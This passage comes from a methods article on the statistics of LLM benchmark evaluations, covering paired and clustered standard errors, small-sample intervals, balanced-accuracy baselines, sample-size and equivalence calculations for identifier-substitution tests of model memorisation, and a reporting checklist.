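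A paired analysis could change the conclusion about o4-mini. Its gap would pass the usual 95% threshold if its item scores in the two conditions had a correlation of about 0.75 or more. The correlation in the invented test is 0.77, but finding o4-mini's own correlation would require its item-by-item results.

### Items that share a paper

These calculations treat every item as a separate piece of evidence. But CGBench's 239 items come from only 120 papers, and a model that recognizes a PMID may do better on every item from that paper. The usual correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by the design effect,

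1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports that scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

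CGBench is much less concentrated. With two items per paper and a ρ of 0.5, its standard errors would grow by 22%. GPT-4o's drop of 0.231 would still be more than four standard errors. Its gain of 0.097 from the true PMID, the largest gain in tertiary precision among the three models, would be 1.9 standard errors, just below the threshold. The items also cluster by expert panel, since one panel supplied 41 of them and the median panel only five. Anyone with the item scores could use Miller's formula to calculate clustered standard errors directly, without guessing ρ.

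### Fifteen items after the cutoff

The formula for the standard error also works backwards. If a paper reports a share p and its standard error, the number of items is about

n = p(1 − p)/SE²

Only 15 CGBench items came after the November 2024 cutoff, a number that can be calculated from the recall and standard error on those items. Queen and colleagues report a recall of 0.267 for GPT-4o, with a standard error of 0.114, which gives 0.267 × 0.733/0.114², or about 15. The recall of 0.600 for o4-mini, with a standard error of 0.126, also gives about 15.

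With so few items, the interval of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks and found such intervals too narrow. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which allows for small samples. GPT-4o got 4 out of 15 right, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.11 to 0.52. That range includes its recall of 0.439 on the older verdicts. Pairing can't help here because the older and newer verdicts are different items.

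### Two baselines for the cancer trials

In the study by Windisch and colleagues, always answering "positive" would be right for 58.4% of the cancer trials. Balanced accuracy is another way to allow for this uneven split. It averages the share of successful trials that the model called positive and the share of failed trials that it called negative. Always answering "positive" gets every successful trial right and every failed trial wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

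| DOI only | Accuracy (95% interval) | Successful trials right | Failed trials right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.73) | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A program that always answers "positive" would be 58.4% accurate. The accuracy intervals for Gemini and Claude include that figure, so neither model was clearly more accurate than the program. But all three balanced accuracies are at least four standard errors above 0.5.

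These results are consistent because the two baselines test different things. Comparing accuracy with 58.4% shows whether the model gets more answers right than always saying "positive" would. Comparing balanced accuracy with 0.5 shows whether the model's answers are related to the outcomes. Gemini called about 144 trials negative, and about 78 of those had failed. It therefore got only about 12 more answers right than always saying "positive" would have, gaining 78 and losing 66. But it called 75% of the failed trials negative and only 45% of the successful ones, so its answers were related to the outcomes.

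Balanced accuracy is the better measure for detecting what a model can get from an identifier, but separating memory of the trials from clues in the DOI still requires matched random DOIs.

### Why the differences are not shares of the score

Even with tiny standard errors, F − T and T − R would not show how many points came from reading and how many from memory, mainly because the two sources overlap. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions by reading the papers and 50 from memory, including 40 that it can answer either way. Ignoring guesses, it gets 90 right with the papers and 50 without them, a drop of 40. If an experimenter could block its memory instead, it would get 80, a drop of 10. The two drops add up to 50 rather than 90 because neither includes the 40 questions that the model can answer either way.

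The missing 40 questions are those the model could answer either from the papers or from memory. The drop of 40 measures what the papers add to the model's memory, which is only half of what it could answer by reading alone. The drop doesn't show how the model answered the missing 40 when it had both the papers and its memory.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes the extreme cases in credit scoring. Removing one of two records that report the same missed payment loses no information, so each record appears worthless. But if two facts are informative only together, removing either loses all their information, so each appears to provide all of it. CGBench probably has items of the second kind, where a model needs both the paper and the variant's name, because one paper can support different codes for different variants.

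The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages what each source adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second. It credits reading with 60 of the 90 answers and memory with 30. The shares now add up, but only because the method divides the overlap equally, without showing which source the model used.

Ceilings and floors also distort the differences. Gemini got 88% of the cancer trials right from their titles, so the abstracts could add at most 12 points, however heavily it relied on them. GPT-4o's tertiary precision with random PMIDs was 0.055, and blind guessing gets 0.038, so it could fall only another 0.017 before reaching chance. A model that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the papers as much as one that falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

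### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on the size of the drop and on how many items change outcome between the two conditions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for right-or-wrong scores. With q for the share of items that change and d for the drop, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − d²)/d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d.

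Suppose a designer wants to detect a drop of 5 points and expects 20% of the items to change, with 12.5% going from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. Then

n = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025 ≈ 620

With the same 20%, detecting a drop of 10 points requires about 150 items, and detecting a drop of 3 points requires about 1,740. A test with 205 items, the number CGBench used, could reliably detect a drop of about 9 points. If the items come in pairs from the same paper and ρ is 0.5, the required number of items rises from 620 to 930.

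Without pairing, distinguishing a score of 0.70 from 0.65 would take about 1,370 items in each condition. Kotawala found a similar saving in real data, where the paired formula needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items across 40 comparisons between models. With three of the five power-calculation tools and formulas Kotawala tried, multiplying the output by (1 − r) to allow for pairing gave 515 items when the correct number was 1,028.

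Asking each question several times also makes smaller drops detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The answers have to be averaged within each question because they don't count as separate questions. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. This can change the model's behavior, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance that averaging cannot remove.

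### Several random identifiers per item

The choice of random identifier adds noise to the score. One PMID might belong to a paper on a related gene, while another might make the model refuse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues that researchers should treat choices such as the prompt and the judge model as sources of error, and the choice of random identifier is another such source. Using the same random identifier for every item would be worse, because any peculiarity of that identifier would affect the whole score and adding items would not average it out.

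Drawing several codes for each item and averaging the scores reduces this noise, and the first few draws help most. In Miller's example of repeated answers, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two-thirds. The figures would differ for random codes, but the pattern should be similar.

Drawing several sets of random codes also shows how much scores can differ when memory is not involved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests a method for detecting changes in a model by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, where the method should find no difference. An identifier experiment can run the same check by comparing scores from two sets of random codes. If o4-mini's scores with two random sets typically differed by 0.04, its gap of 0.042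 between true and random PMIDs would not be evidence of memory.

An experimenter could score the true identifiers alongside 19 matched random sets and rank the 20 scores. If the true identifiers were no more useful than the random ones, they would rank first about one time in 20.

### Showing that a difference is small

Benchmark builders often want to claim that memory did not help. Finding no significant difference between T and R isn't enough, since a small test will rarely detect one even if it exists. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that the researcher first chooses a margin below which a difference would not matter, then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the data pass if the 90% confidence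 interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that would be of interest.

Suppose Queen and colleagues had chosen a margin of 5 points (0.05). With the assumed errors, the 90% interval for o4-mini's gap runs from −0.028 to 0.112. The interval includes zero but extends well past 0.05, so the experiment shows neither that the true PMIDs helped o4-mini nor that they made no real difference.

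*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for the number of items such tests need. For a margin of 5 points and 20% of items changing outcome, the formula gives 495. If the true difference is zero, a test with 495 items has an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of more than 5 points, which is the result that matters for memory. It has only about a 60% chance of ruling out both a gain and a loss of that size, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 685 items.

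A model can recall a fair number of papers and still stay within a 5-point margin. In the invented test, 5 points is 10 right answers. The model already gets 66% right with random PMIDs, so each paper it newly recalls adds only about a third of a right answer on average. It could recall about 29 of the 200 papers from their PMIDs before the gain reached 5 points. An equivalence test also measures only what the model recalls from the identifier, not everything it remembers.

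A net difference near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of a model on mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong between the versions and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. True PMIDs could similarly help a model on some papers and mislead it on others.

### What a benchmark paper should report

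A paper that uses identifier substitution should include:

- The scores in the full-text, true-identifier, random-identifier and no-document conditions on the same items, with the number of items and the number of source papers.
- A confidence interval for each difference, calculated from pairs and clustered by source paper.
- The number of items that were right only in the first condition and only in the second, for each pair of conditions.
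- Separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and replies that the scoring program could not read.
- The score from always giving the most common answer and, for yes-or-no questions, the balanced accuracy.
- The method of choosing random identifiers, the number per item, and how much the scores varied between sets.
- The margin behind any claim that memory made no difference, with the date on which the researchers set it.
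- The model version, its settings, the number of answers per item and the exact scoring rules. Singh changed only the program that extracted answers from one model's output, and its accuracy went from 0.232 to 0.566.
- Whether the claims concern only these items or all items of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, treat these as two different quantities, and the second is more uncertain.
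- The model's answer to every item in every condition.

Item-by-item results are the most useful of these, because readers can calculate most of the others from them. They are also rare in at least one neighboring field. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks the claim covered or a margin set in advance.
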